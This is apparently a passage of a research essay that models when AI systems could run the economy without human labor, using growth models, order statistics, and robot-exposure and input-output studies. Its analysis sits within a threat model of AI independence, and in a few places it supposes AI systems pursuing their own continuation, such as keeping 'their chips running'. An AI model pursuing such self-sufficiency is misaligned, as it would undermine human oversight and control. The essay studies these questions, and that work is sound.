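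To measure how fast automation has spread, Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list essential tasks in each industry and estimate how far firms had automated each one over the decades. They call this a heroic measurement. The estimated automated share for private business was 33 percent in 1950, 55 percent in 1975, 72 percent in 2000 and 81 percent in 2023. The share that people still do therefore shrank by a little under 2 percent a year, a rate that would halve it about every 40 years. Extrapolating that rate never brings the share to zero, so we cannot use the past trend to predict when, or whether, firms will automate the last tasks.

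Jones and Tonetti also estimate how much weak links hold growth back. Software is about 2 percent of the US economy, and unlimited free software would raise GDP by only about 2 percent, assuming σ is ½. In a second calculation, machines do all cognitive work, worth about a third of GDP, with infinite productivity. GDP would then rise by about 18 percent with σ at 0.3, their preferred value, by 50 percent at ½, and more than triple at ¾, so the result depends heavily on a number that is hard to measure. The calculation also holds the rest of the economy fixed, so it leaves out what displaced workers would produce in the remaining jobs, the effect behind Binder's claim that output could grow 20-fold.

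The main simulation does let the economy adjust. Better machines raise output, some of which pays for research that improves the machines further. In the version calibrated to American business since 1950, this feedback makes growth accelerate slowly, to only about 2.5 percent a year by 2075. Incomes in 2060 are 13 percent higher than they would have been with constant growth. These figures come from the March 2026 draft, which Jones and Tonetti mark as preliminary. The record of past inventions also suggests that growth will change slowly. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) notes that US income per person has grown at about 2 percent a year since 1870, through the arrival of electricity, engines, antibiotics and computers.

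Jones and Tonetti run the simulation with three assumptions about how automation ends. In the first, machines never learn to do 3 percent of tasks. In the second, the share of tasks done by people keeps shrinking but never quite reaches zero. In the third, machines take over every task at some date. The long-run outcomes differ enormously, but growth rates are almost identical for the next 75 years. People therefore couldn't tell from growth statistics whether AI was about to stop depending on their labor.

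A faster version assumes that machines everywhere improve as quickly as they have in the computer industry, 9.5 percentage points a year faster than people. Growth then passes 6 percent by 2030 and approaches 10 percent by 2040. Income becomes infinite shortly before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people. The model no longer describes anything real at that point, but the date is a rough guide to when machines take over the last human tasks. That date is earlier than Lee's median and much later than Cotra's.

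### Late is different from gradual

Moravec's paradox suggests that physical tasks will be the last weak links. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (Bara, 2025) adds this idea to a growth model by the economist Pascual Restrepo. In Restrepo's model, AI can do any human task with enough computing power, so as computing power grows, AI takes over all the work that growth depends on and workers' share of income shrinks toward zero. Bara adds the assumption that physical work takes far more computation than cognitive work.

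He finds that people keep an essential physical task indefinitely if the world's supply of computing power stops growing before it is enough to replace the workers, or if no amount of computing power can do the task. In either case, workers keep a lasting share of national income. Otherwise, machines eventually take over physical work as well.

Bara illustrates the delay with a model economy that has one cognitive task and one physical task. Replacing an hour of physical work takes ten million times as much computation as replacing an hour of cognitive work, and computing power grows by about 22 percent a year. Machines take over the cognitive task after 11.5 years and the physical task after about 92.

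The 92-year delay depends on a starting value that looks like a mistake. Bara puts the world's AI computing capacity at about 10²² operations per second, but the example starts with 10²² operations per *year*, and a year has more than 30 million seconds. With the per-second figure, there would already be enough computing power for the cognitive task, and there would be enough for the physical task in about six years. Six years is not a forecast either, because the example has only half a million full-time workers to replace, while AI's supply chain may employ tens of millions. Correcting the starting value would remove the long delay but would not change the conditions for permanent human work.

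Even if the long delay is correct, the example would not show that tasks will be automated at different times. Bara gives physical work a single cost, so all of it becomes automatable at once. Someone could accept Moravec's paradox, expect robots to be useless for decades, and still expect the dependence to end suddenly once they became useful. To show that the tasks will be automated one by one, a sceptic needs evidence that physical tasks differ in how hard they are to automate, as handling parcels differs from handling mixed goods.

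### Whether the economists assume the answer

Critics of Jones and Tonetti mostly object to how they arrange the tasks. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) argues that nothing in the model is specific to AI, and that an economist would have recognized all its parts ten years ago. In the model, new ideas improve machines at the same rate in every task. Coey instead expects companies to direct their research at the tasks that are holding production up, because those offer the most profit. He would also add digital workers, whose numbers could grow quickly, as a separate kind of labor.

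This seems right about the simulations, including the fast one. Jones and Tonetti fitted the distances between tasks to data from 1950 to 2023, and they keep those distances when they assume that machines improve as fast as computers. Tasks are then automated sooner, but in the same order and with the same relative spacing. A general-purpose robot that suddenly became good at hundreds of neglected tasks would shrink the distances, and estimates from past data can't rule that out. Jones and Tonetti describe their simulations as inherently speculative, but Coey concedes that it "takes a model to beat a model" and does not offer one.

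*Data-Driven Automation* (2026) models machines that improve with data, where using more machines on a task produces more data about it. When tasks are poor substitutes for one another, firms put extra machines into the tasks with the least data. Those tasks catch up, and automation continues until it is complete. In this model, the weak links that slow growth for Jones and Tonetti attract the investment that removes them. This is a reason to expect the last tasks to be automated, though it doesn't predict when, and it requires machines that are good enough at a task to be worth using while they are still learning it.

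The blog Bayesian Investor traces the disagreement to how general AI will be. Its writer accepts that weak links exist but thinks human labor will soon stop being one of them. He argues that AI crossed a threshold about ten years ago, when systems began to apply what they learned on one task to others, and that Jones's data end too early to show the effect. He expects robots that can do general labor as well as a typical person by about 2030, and economic growth of at least 30 percent a year by 2040. Jones's fastest scenario, in a later version than the March draft, has growth of 13 percent.

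Jones and Tonetti list five kinds of work that people will probably do for several more decades: caring for a confused patient with dementia, rewiring a renovated building, running a kindergarten class, negotiating a business deal and playing professional sports. The blog's best point is that some of these are unnecessary for expanding an industrial empire. AI systems that only wanted to keep their chips running would have no kindergartens. They would need electrical work, though, and the blog's case that robots will soon do it is weak. It cites two robot-learning projects and claims, without much argument, that AI's rapid progress on cognitive tasks will extend to physical ones.

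He also disagrees with Cotra, who suspects that software is what is missing. He thinks robot software mostly needs more data and computing power, and that ordinary hardware engineering is now the main constraint. If both are partly right, robots need at least two advances rather than one to do general labor.

Even if experts agreed about robots, they might still disagree about the economy. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) found that experts disagree mainly about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less about how quickly AI will progress.

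### What would count against the sceptics

To see whether he was wrong, Lee would watch how many humanoid robots companies make, what they can do, and especially how much they cost to buy and repair. A rapid rise in their number would convince him he was wrong even if the robots were not very good, because people could redesign machines to suit them. If humanoids filled a growing share of jobs, he could imagine them reaching 100 percent after a decade or so. If robotics advanced quickly but companies still bought few humanoids, he would take that as a sign that people would keep an essential role.

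Cotra doesn't think humanoids are so special. She would count specialized machines as progress if they reduced the number of people in the supply chain, though she accepts that the last stretch may need a humanoid or something more exotic. One could test the two views by seeing whether companies can remove the last person from a site. If mines and power stations ran for years without anyone visiting to make repairs, that would break the 95 to 99 percent pattern.

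The graded view would hold up if each new kind of work needed its own data, hardware and years of trials. Robots moving from folding towels to wiring buildings within a year or two, with the same model and little new training, would seriously weaken it. For Jones and Tonetti, the key measure is the share of tasks that people still do, which has been shrinking by a little under 2 percent a year. A fall of 10 or 20 percent a year would suggest that the old spacing between tasks no longer held, particularly if the newly automated tasks included small ones that no company had ever tried to automate.

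## When a shared cause makes the threshold sharp

Cotra expects most of the remaining tasks to be automated at about the same time, and Lee expects them to be automated one by one. These descriptions are vague enough that both could fit the same history. If machines took over 90 percent of the essential tasks by 2040 and the rest by 2044, Cotra could fairly call that about the same time, and Lee could point to the four years in which people still held the last jobs. A simple model replaces these phrases with a number of years and shows what would make that number small. The inputs here are illustrations, not forecasts.

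### Splitting each date in two

Give every essential task a date, $T_i$, on which machines could carry on with it if the people who do it disappeared. Then split that date into two parts:

$$T_i = C + e_i$$

$C$ is the date of the shared cause, the capability that many tasks depend on. Under the training argument, this would be a generalist robot model good enough for varied physical work. Under the intelligence argument, it would be an AI that can do any remote job. The task-specific delay, $e_i$, covers whatever else makes the automation of task $i$ earlier or later, such as a missing sensor, a slow regulator, or the years before any company notices the task. Delays can be negative, since robots were welding car bodies long before anyone had a generalist model.

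Dependence ends when machines take over the last task, which happens at

$$\max_i T_i = C + \max_i e_i.$$

Whether the threshold is sharp depends on how long the last few tasks hold out after most of the others have gone. With 100 tasks, one reasonable measure is the wait from the 90th task to the last. If $e_{(90)}$ is the 90th-smallest delay and $e_{(100)}$ the largest, the wait is

$$(C + e_{(100)}) - (C + e_{(90)}) = e_{(100)} - e_{(90)}.$$

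Changing $C$, the date when robots become generally capable, shifts every takeover date equally, so the gaps between them stay the same. Suppose three tasks have delays of zero, one and four years. If $C$ is 2035, machines take them over in 2035, 2036 and 2039. If $C$ is 2060, the dates are 2060, 2061 and 2064. The last task comes three years after the second in both cases. Uncertainty about $C$ therefore makes the date of the threshold uncertain, but it is no reason to expect a gradual threshold, because that depends only on the spread of the delays.

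A threshold can also be sharp when more than one advance is missing, as long as the remaining tasks all need the same advances. Cotra suspects that software is holding robots back, while Bayesian Investor blames hardware. If every remaining task needs both better software and better hands, $C$ is the later of the two dates, and all the tasks become automatable then. The threshold becomes gradual if some tasks need only the software, because those can be automated before the hands are ready.

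### One hundred tasks

To get numbers, assume that the delays follow a normal distribution and that every pair of tasks has the same correlation, $\rho$, between its dates. *Maximum of sparsely equicorrelated Gaussian fields and applications* (2026) writes such variables in a standard form, as $\sqrt{\rho}$ times a shared normal term plus $\sqrt{1-\rho}$ times an individual one. The shared term here is the uncertainty about $C$, and the individual terms are the delays. If the date of each task has a total standard deviation of five years, the standard deviation of the delays is

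$$s_e = 5\sqrt{1-\rho}.$$

A correlation of 0.9 therefore means that 90 percent of the variance in a task's date comes from the shared cause.

The next step is to find how far apart the 90th and the last of 100 normal delays tend to be. Cook (2022), in *Order statistics for normal distributions*, gives an exact formula for the expected value of a ranked draw from a standard normal distribution, which has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one. It is equivalent to

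$$E(r,n) = r\binom{n}{r}\int_0^1 \Phi^{-1}(u)\,u^{n-r}\,(1-u)^{r-1}\,du.$$

Here $r$ is a draw's rank counting down from the largest, $\binom{n}{r}$ is the number of ways to choose $r$ draws out of $n$, and $\Phi^{-1}(u)$ is the point with a share $u$ of the area under the bell curve to its left. The last task has $r = 1$, and evaluating the integral numerically gives 2.508. The 90th task is the eleventh from the top, so $r = 11$ and the integral gives 1.250. The difference is 1.258 standard deviations of the delays. The same figure can be used for every correlation, because *Moments of Order Statistics from the Equicorrelated Multivariate Normal Distribution* (Owen and Steck, 1962) shows how to get the results for any equal correlation from those for uncorrelated variables.

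For a correlation of 0.5, the delays have a standard deviation of 5 × √0.5, or 3.54 years, and the expected wait is 1.258 × 3.54, or 4.4 years. The other rows use the same calculation. The last column uses 2.508 alone because the average task has a delay of zero.

| Correlation between task dates | Standard deviation of delays (years) | Expected wait from the 90th task to the last (years) | Expected lag of the last task behind the average task (years) |
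|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.00 | 6.3 | 12.5 |
| 0.5 | 3.54 | 4.4 | 8.9 |
| 0.9 | 1.58 | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.6 | 1.3 |

The wait shrinks with the square root of $1-\rho$, so a correlation of 0.5 shortens it by only 30 percent. Even at 0.9, people would still hold some essential jobs for about two years after machines had taken over the 90th task. The expected wait falls to one year only at a correlation of about 0.975. Evidence that physical tasks have a lot in common is therefore not enough to support a sharp threshold, because nearly everything that determines when machines can do each task would have to be shared.

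Correlation can also mislead, because a forecaster can raise it by becoming less sure about $C$. Suppose the delays have a standard deviation of two years. If the standard deviation of $C$ is five years, the correlation is 25/29, or 0.86. If it is 20 years, the correlation is 400/404, or 0.99. The expected wait is about two and a half years in both cases. The table doesn't show this because it fixes the total at five years, so more uncertainty about the shared cause has to mean smaller delays. Estimating the delays in years is therefore a better way to measure the width of the threshold than using the correlation.

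The wait also grows with the number of tasks, but slowly. Collier pointed out that thousands of component parts go into AI's supply chain. With a correlation of 0.9, the expected wait from the 90 percent mark to the last task is 3.1 years for 1,000 tasks and 4.1 years for 10,000, roughly double the figure for 100. The growth is slow because very long delays are rare in a normal distribution. They may be more common in reality.

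### Sharp and soon

A sharp threshold could be far away. If $C$ is 2075 and the delays have a standard deviation of six months, people remain essential for half a century and then stop being essential within a year or two. A gradual one could begin almost immediately. If $C$ is 2030 and the delays have a standard deviation of five years, the average task is automated in 2030, but the last one is not automated, on average, until the early 2040s.

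Cotra's median of ten years and Lee's of 50 are forecasts of the end date, $C + \max e_i$, so we can't tell from them how much of the wait comes from $C$ and how much from the slowest task. Lee's remarks suggest that he expects long delays, and his 10 or 20 percent chance of "never" amounts to a chance that at least one delay is infinite. But somebody could share his median and still expect a very sharp threshold. Evidence that robots are improving faster than expected would be a reason to expect an earlier $C$, but we would learn little from it about the spread.

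The spread does affect the end date. If the average task is automated in 2040, the end of dependence in the table comes in about 2041 at a correlation of 0.99, and in the early 2050s if the dates are uncorrelated. Sceptics who expect long delays are therefore right to expect dependence to end later and more gradually, even if they agree with the optimists about the typical task.

A sharp threshold doesn't have a predictable date either. At a correlation of 0.99, the date of the shared cause still has a standard deviation of nearly five years. A forecaster would expect most of the last jobs to go within months of one another, but would have to allow a range of about 20 years for when that happens.

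### Three stragglers

The normal assumption treats all tasks as alike, with delays that vary around a common average. But the tasks that hold out may be quite different from the rest. Suppose that 97 of the 100 tasks depend on the shared cause and fall together, while each of the other three waits for an unrelated advance. Lee's objections supply three candidates, which are a robot hand with a good sense of touch, parts that last for years without repair, and the unwritten knowledge of Taiwan's chip workers. If each advance has a 70 percent chance of having arrived by the time the 97 tasks fall, the chance that all three have arrived is

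$$0.7 \times 0.7 \times 0.7 \approx 0.34.$$

So there is about a two in three chance that AI still depends on human labor at that point, even though machines can do at least 97 percent of the tasks and each of the three advances was more likely than not to be ready. If ten advances were needed instead of three, the chance that all of them are ready would fall below 3 percent. For a 90 percent chance that all three are ready, each would need to be about 96.5 percent likely.

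Multiplying the probabilities assumes that the advances are independent, which may be too pessimistic because better AI might help with all three. If they always arrived together, the chance of getting all three would be 70 percent, which is the highest it could be.

An average correlation would hide the three stragglers. One hundred tasks form 4,950 pairs, and 4,656 of these are among the 97 tasks that fall together, so the average is 0.94 even if the stragglers have no correlation with anything. A forecaster who put 0.94 into the normal model would expect to wait about a year and a half from the 90th task to the last. But if any straggler still missing when the 97 fall takes another ten years on average, with the same chance of arriving in any given year, the expected wait is 7.7 years, counting the cases with no wait.

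This is why a list of tasks that machines have mastered together is weak evidence about the end of AI's dependence on human labor. The list could grow to 97 of 100 tasks, and we would still learn nothing from it about the other three. It would be more informative to look for tasks that depend on something else.

### Why the laggards may catch up

The model takes the delays as given. But if companies direct their research at whatever holds up production, as Coey expects, the delays for the last few tasks would shrink.

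According to *Data-Driven Automation*, tasks with little data catch up with the rest, at least in proportion, exactly when σ is below 1/η. Here σ comes from the weak-link formula, and η measures how strongly a task's data improve the machines that do it. η lies between zero and one because each extra hour of data helps less than the last. Essential tasks always meet the condition, since σ is below one and 1/η is above one. With σ at ½ and η at 0.2, values used in the paper's simulations, a task whose data are half as useful ends up with about two-thirds as much data as the easier task and does not fall further behind.

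Data from one task can also improve performance on others. If data from every task improve every other task, directly or through a chain of related tasks, then in the same model machines eventually do everything, whatever the values of σ and η. Sorting bolts might help a robot learn to fit them, and fitting bolts might help it learn to repair a pump. Such links are one way a shared cause could operate.

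Neighboring steps in a workflow may also be automated all at once. Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, model a firm that can hand several consecutive steps to AI and have a person check only the final result.

Their example has three steps, which would take a person 25, 6 and 8 units of time. AI succeeds at them 95, 30 and 90 percent of the time, and one check of its work takes a person 4 units. If the firm considered each step separately, it would leave the first two to the person and give AI only the third, for a total time of 35.4 units. If AI does all three and the person checks only the end, repeating the whole run until it works, the expected time is 4 / (0.95 × 0.3 × 0.9), or 15.6 units. The firm therefore gives AI the middle step even though AI fails at it 70 percent of the time.

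A shared cause can turn smooth progress into a jump. In a two-step version, AI reliability rises steadily on a scale from zero to one. The firm uses no AI below 0.5, gives it the easy step from there to about 0.92, and then gives it both. At 0.92, automating the hard step becomes cheaper than keeping a person on it, even though reliability is still rising steadily. Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, get a similar result from a different mechanism, in which the quality of the product depends on multiplying the quality of every task. Firms may then have to automate several tasks at once, even when the machines improve gradually. *Workflows and Automation* adds that workers often keep doing tasks that machines could do, because the practice makes them better at their other tasks. Automating the first few tasks in a group linked this way adds little output, and most of the gain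 comes from automating the rest.

There is some evidence for chaining, though it comes from chatbot use rather than robots. Demirer and colleagues used data from Anthropic, which had matched millions of conversations with its chatbot Claude to O\*NET's lists of tasks. After they controlled for the type of occupation or task, people were four to six percentage points more likely to use AI for a task if they also used it for the one just before or after. Using AI for a task two places away made no clear difference. O\*NET doesn't list tasks in order, so the researchers used a language model to order them for this test.

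Chaining seems less promising for the tasks at issue here. The three-step chain in the example fails about three times in four. A failed attempt at a report only means another check, but a failed attempt at a live cable may ruin the cable. Chaining also depends on easy steps being next to each other. In the same paper's four-step example, AI does no steps when easy and hard ones alternate, and two when the easy ones are adjacent. Lee's examples, such as the person who has to be at a mine in Chile, are often isolated jobs that come up when something breaks. In this model a person still checks the end of every chain, so chaining reduces the number of people needed but not to zero.

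### Why new laggards may appear

Other factors lengthen the delays. Machines can't start catching up as *Data-Driven Automation* describes until they are good enough at a task to be put to work on it. The paper predicts that companies will get them to that point by paying people to produce the first data or by recording them at work. That seems plausible for a common job, but less so for one that only a handful of people do.

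Even after automation has begun on every task, it can take a long time to finish. With a fixed stock of machines, the share of tasks that people do eventually shrinks in proportion to $t^{-\eta/(1-\eta)}$, where $t$ is time. If η is 0.2, the exponent is −¼, so the elapsed time must grow 16-fold for the share to halve. In one of the paper's simulations, automation appears to shoot up but slows progressively after about 95 percent of tasks. This apparent threshold still leaves people doing the last few percent for a very long time.

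Machines could do those tasks, but people keep them because they do them more cheaply. That matters for self-sufficiency because wages would be irrelevant to AI systems operating without people. Those systems would still need enough machines in the right places, though, and companies would not have bought machines that cost more than workers. The slow ending also depends on the stock of machines being fixed. In the version of the paper's model where the economy can build more machines, automation is complete by a definite date. But that version assumes all tasks are alike, so it leaves out the differences that determine how long the last ones take.

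Stronger data sharing in one part of the economy can also delay the start of automation in another. The paper divides the economy into a core, where tasks share data freely, and a periphery, which gains little from the core's data. As machines in the core improve, using them in the periphery means giving up more output in the core. If software is the core and line repair is the periphery, rapid progress in AI could postpone the robots that AI needs, at least until there were enough machines for both.

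Finally, solving one problem often exposes another. A robot with better eyes may need better fingers, and once it has those, its motors may overheat. Lee recalls that Waymo's self-driving software handled 99 percent of cases correctly ten years ago, and that people then tried to predict when it would reach 99.99 percent, which proved very hard.

Suppose, as a second made-up example, that each of 100 tasks has an even chance of being ready when $C$ arrives. If a task isn't ready, engineers spend a year removing the obstacle, and then there is an even chance that they find another. The average task meets one obstacle, but the task with the most obstacles meets about seven. Dependence therefore lasts about seven years beyond $C$, while a forecaster who studied typical tasks would expect about one. If AI systems did the engineering and cleared each obstacle in a month, dependence would last about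 seven months, but that would be possible only for obstacles that don't require a new machine or a long field trial.

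## What the remaining manual work requires

One advance in robotics could end AI's dependence on people only if that advance is what machines need to do all the jobs people still do. Binder has made the most direct attempt to check this. He worked out which jobs an economy would need if it did little except build more of itself, then asked what a machine would need to take over each one.

### The work in an economy that builds itself

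Binder started from US input-output tables, in which government statisticians record what every industry buys from every other. The entry for aluminum smelting might list the electricity, ore and machining that go into the metal. The economist Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s. In 1945 he used it to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and came within a couple of percentage points. The most recent full set of tables covers 2017 and tracks 402 industries.

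In *The AI industrial explosion*, Binder modeled an economy in which computing and robot bodies replace the human labor in every industry, in proportion to the labor that industry used. He then calculated which mix of industries could reproduce itself fastest if it reinvested all its output. Machinery, metals and other heavy industry make up a far larger share of this economy than of today's. Consumer goods and most services almost disappear, along with the work of waiters, teachers and lawyers, because they aren't needed to build more robots.

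Binder used O\*NET to break the occupations this mix of industries requires into detailed work activities, weighted each activity by the number of people who do it, and sorted the activities by what a machine would need to do them.

| What the task needs | Share of the labor |
|---|---|
| No body, because the economy could drop the task or an AI could do it remotely | More than half |
| Control of a machine such as a car or a crane | 6 percent |
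| Perception, such as reading an instrument or measuring a part | 8 percent |
| Movement and manual dexterity | 33 percent |

Binder then divided the manual third by where people do it. About half is factory work, 32 percent is field work done outdoors in uncontrolled places, and the remaining 18 percent is in occupations that install, maintain and repair equipment.

These figures are evidence against the premise that most of the remaining work needs skilled hands in unpredictable places. Field work and repair together make up half of the manual third, or about a sixth of all the labor. Automating most of the rest depends on AI that can handle paperwork and coordination, or on factories arranged to suit the machines. The premise could still become true later if AI took over the desk work and robots took over the factories, because field work and repair would then be most of what was left.

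Hours of labor are also a poor guide to which tasks could stop the whole process. A repair that only 50 people in the country know how to do adds almost nothing to Binder's shares, but in the weakest-link model it can halt production just as completely as a job that employs a million. Binder guesses that engineers who had to automate everything today would fail on a few percent of the tasks, which would be enough to keep AI dependent on people.

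### What rests on Binder's own judgment

The occupations and activities come from official data, but Binder chose the categories and decided where each activity belongs. He counts inspection as perception, for example, because a company could install sensors and send the readings to an AI. That works for reading a pressure gauge, but less well when a technician opens a cabinet to look at a terminal, finds it loose and tightens it.

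Binder calls the split between factory, field and repair work approximate, since factory workers spend some of their time fixing machines and much maintenance work is routine servicing. He thinks construction tasks, taken as a group, seem like the kind of thing machines can do, but says a rigorous study would grade each task separately, which he hasn't done.

Small but essential trades may also be hidden in the tables. A reader of *The AI industrial explosion* suggested that chip production would delay everything else. Binder replied that he doubted it but had not investigated in detail, and that the problem could be hidden inside a larger sector.

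Finally, his workforce belongs to an economy that grows as fast as it can. Construction work depends on how much new plant is built each year, while repair work depends on how much plant already exists. An AI population that kept its hardware running and multiplied slowly would need fewer builders, so repairers would make up a larger share of its workforce. The 18 percent is therefore probably too low for the bare self-sufficiency that Cotra defined.

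### What other measures of jobs find

Researchers were treating hand skills as a single obstacle well before robots could learn from large collections of data. In 2013 Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne, of the University of Oxford, estimated how easily computers could take over 702 US occupations. They identified perception and manipulation, creative intelligence, and social intelligence as the three engineering bottlenecks. They measured the first with three O\*NET ratings: finger dexterity, manual dexterity, and how often people work in cramped spaces or awkward positions. With help from machine-learning researchers, they labeled 70 occupations by hand, then used a statistical model to extend the labels to the others. They estimated that about 47 percent of US employment was at high risk of automation.

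Frey and Osborne expected computers to replace many office, transport and production workers first. Progress would then slow while engineers worked on perception and manipulation, and a later wave would depend on creative and social intelligence. The order has turned out differently, because language models can already write essays and sales pitches while robots still do very little repair work. Frey and Osborne were right that perception and manipulation would be hard to automate, but they did not test whether the two were one problem. They grouped ratings for finger dexterity, manual dexterity and cramped work spaces under one heading because it seemed sensible. A plumber often needs finger dexterity in cramped spaces, while a watchmaker needs the dexterity but rarely works in such spaces.

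In Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* (2026), Russell Legate-Yang and Maxim Massenkoff scored job tasks by how well existing robots can do them. They covered about 900 occupations and 19,000 tasks, and Anthropic's model Claude helped with the scoring, according to *Robotar kan ta över fler arbetsuppgifter* on the Swedish business news site Dagens PS. The paper found that robots can do about three-quarters of the physical tasks in the US economy, though mostly in limited settings.

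*El muro de los costes* (2026), an article in the Spanish newspaper El Español, reports that robots can do 49.8 percent of physical tasks only in a place built for them, such as an assembly line. Today's robots cannot do another 26.3 percent anywhere, because they lack the fine motor skill or balance. That leaves about 24 percent that they can do in more ordinary surroundings. Drivers and machine operators dominate the list of most exposed jobs, which fits Binder's view that replacing the person at the controls is one of the easier steps.

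Anthropic reports that robots can do little of the work of general repairers even in highly controlled environments, so a tidier workplace would not be enough to automate repair. Dagens PS attributes the difficulty to both finger dexterity and the unpredictable situations mechanics face.

Legate-Yang and Massenkoff also estimated that over the past 50 years, robots have each year become able to do about 2 percent of the physical work that was previously beyond them. At that rate, the remaining work halves roughly every 34 years. If Cotra is right that robots will become able to do most of the remaining physical tasks at about the same time, progress will have to speed up sharply. Nothing in the record so far shows that this has begun, but most of that record predates generalist robot models.

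A robot with a job's central skill may still lack the others. Welding robots exist, but Dagens PS notes that they need other equipment for the work around the weld. El Español reports that replacing people in jobs such as welding, cleaning and dishwashing costs between 3.8 and nearly six times as much as employing them. Packing by hand is a rare exception, where the robot costs $45,400 a year and the worker costs $49,000. Across the economy, robots compete with people on cost in only 0.3 percent of tasks, and Anthropic calculates that this share would take 40 years to reach 10 percent if robot prices kept falling at their past rate.

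### Taking one capability away

Sartor, Seamans and Thompson (2026), in *How exposed is work to robotics?*, came closer to testing the shared capability itself. They used 78 academic, industry and standards documents to list 16 robot capabilities, including grasping, in-hand manipulation, touch and force sensing, and movement over ground. A language model then rated how closely each capability relates to each of the 52 human abilities in O\*NET. They ranked 774 occupations by exposure to robotics by combining these ratings with the abilities each job demands.

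Installation and repair jobs score nearly as high on this index as production jobs, whereas Anthropic puts general repair near the bottom. The two results are compatible because Sartor and colleagues told the language model to assume that the robot already had each capability, and they describe their index as an upper bound on where automation could reach. Capable robots would change repair work a great deal, but present robots mostly cannot do it.

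Next, they removed one capability at a time and ranked the occupations again. Removing in-hand manipulation moved the average occupation by only 1.2 percentile points. Physical collaboration with people mattered most, at 2.5 points, and touch and force sensing mattered least, at 0.4. But removing all four kinds of manipulation together had 2.5 times the effect that the four had separately. Sartor and colleagues conclude that the index doesn't depend heavily on any single capability, but does depend heavily on whole groups of them, particularly manipulation and mobility.

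The test was not built to settle the question, though sceptics could quote its result. The index adds the capabilities up, so a robot that lost in-hand manipulation would keep its points for grasping. But a mechanic can't turn a nut with better grasping alone, and Sartor and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot represent a task that needs several capabilities at once. The test also measures changes in rank. If every job relied on touch equally, removing touch would lower every score by the same amount and leave the ranking unchanged, so a capability that is essential to every job could seem unimportant.

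Hand skill is only part of what makes physical work hard for AI. In *A theory-based AI automation exposure index*, Schaal (2025) scored 19,000 O\*NET tasks on four obstacles, including how much unwritten knowledge a task requires and how much data exists about it. Maintenance, agriculture and construction ranked as the least exposed to AI.

These measures agree more than they would if they were independent. Putka, Voss and Lewis (2026), in *Indexing the Impact of AI within the O\*NET System*, reviewed 19 major studies of AI's impact on work and found that most relied heavily on O\*NET. Binder, Legate-Yang and Massenkoff, Sartor and colleagues, and Schaal all use it too, so an activity that O\*NET describes badly could distort all their results in the same way. Evidence from commercial use doesn't rely on O\*NET, and it points in a similar direction. Epoch AI finds that companies use object-handling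 robots mostly for simple tasks in controlled places, with warehouse picking as the clearest example, and that the robots become less reliable as tasks gain steps or surroundings vary.

### Six jobs side by side

Occupational scores average over many tasks, which hides what each task requires. The table compares six jobs in or near AI's supply chain by how much of each requirement a person meets when doing the job on today's equipment. The ratings are rough judgments, and an experienced technician would probably change a few of them.

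| Job | Fine finger control | Touch without sight | High force | Difficult access | Soft materials | Fault diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swapping a data-center part | Some | Some | Little | Little | Some | Little |
| Repairing a chip-plant vacuum pump | Much | Much | Much | Some | Some | Much |
| Splicing a power cable | Much | Some | Much | Much | Much | Some |
| Replacing fiber on a pole | Much | Little | Some | Much | Much | Some |
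| Running an excavator | Little | Some | Much | Some | Some | Little |
| Routing a wire harness | Much | Some | Some | Little | Much | Little |

Swapping a failed drive or power supply is the easiest job because the part slides out by design and monitoring software has usually identified it already. Repairing a vacuum pump is much harder because the mechanic has to work out whether a bearing has worn or residue has blocked a pipe, loosen tight bolts, and fit a seal that may be out of sight.

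Line workers often splice power cables with stiff insulation in manholes. Optical fiber is far more delicate, since the glass is about an eighth of a millimeter thick, but a machine called a fusion splicer aligns and joins the ends. The worker has to get the cable and the splicer into place, clean and load the strands, and coil the slack without breaking anything.

An excavator supplies the force while the operator works the controls. Binder points out that one company already runs autonomous excavators on construction sites. Assembling a wire harness, the bundle of cables that runs through a car or machine, takes hardly any strength, but the wires have no fixed shape. Machines can cut, strip, crimp, splice and tape them, but according to Binder no machine routes a harness from one end to the other. He considers routing the one real gap in factory automation.

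Suppose a company released a robot with fingers as good as a person's, and nothing else about robots changed. Four of the six jobs need a lot of fine finger control, but the robot could not finish any of them. It would still struggle with the loose wires of the harness. On the pole, it would have the same trouble with cable and would also have to climb. The power cable would require strength as well, and the pump would require diagnosis and a sense of touch where the cameras cannot see.

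The same table also shows how one advance could seem to clear everything. A job becomes automatable when the last of the capabilities it needs arrives:

$$T_{\text{job}} = \max(\text{arrival dates of the capabilities the job needs}).$$

In a made-up example that counts only the requirements rated "much", machines become strong enough in 2030, good at diagnosis in 2031, good with their fingers in 2032, good with soft materials in 2034, able to reach difficult places in 2035, and able to work by touch alone in 2038. They would take over the harness in 2034, the fiber and the power cable in 2035, and the pump in 2038. If they became good with their fingers in 2040 instead, and the other dates stayed the same, they would take over all four jobs in 2040.

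In the second case, people would credit the robot with good fingers, though it would have achieved nothing without the five earlier advances. So the threshold can be sharp even if the remaining jobs need different sets of advances, as long as nearly all of them need the last capability to arrive. In this small sample, finger control would meet that condition, but touch without sight would not, because only the pump needs much of it.

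General AI would remove different obstacles than a better hand would. It would handle diagnosis, and Binder argues that it would also help with soft materials, since part of the difficulty is predicting how they will move. It would not by itself give a robot a fingertip that can feel a hidden connector or an arm that can work from a pole. Whether hardware can meet these requirements is a separate question, but the table suggests that the training argument and the intelligence argument each leave something out.

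### Designing the difficulty away

Engineers can also redesign the work to remove a requirement. Binder's examples include power rooms that a factory assembles and tests before shipping, and self-aligning connectors that nobody has to position by feel. Workers in aviation and data centers already replace failed modules and repair them later on a bench. Vacuum pump maintenance could move most of the way toward the data-center row of the table if a robot only had to unplug the pump, wheel it out and bring in another, although a person or machine would still have to rebuild the old one.

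This answer works better for new plants than for old ones. Existing utility poles, manholes and crowded equipment rooms were built for human bodies. Binder expects that some work on this older infrastructure, especially work done by feel in confined places, would stay manual for a while, and that owners would scrap some equipment and keep employing people for the rest. He regards this as a small fraction of labor and expects intense efforts to shrink it. But to be self-sufficient, AI systems would have to replace or do without the old infrastructure, which includes much of the power grid, before they could do without the people who maintain it.

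### Whether human dexterity is one ability

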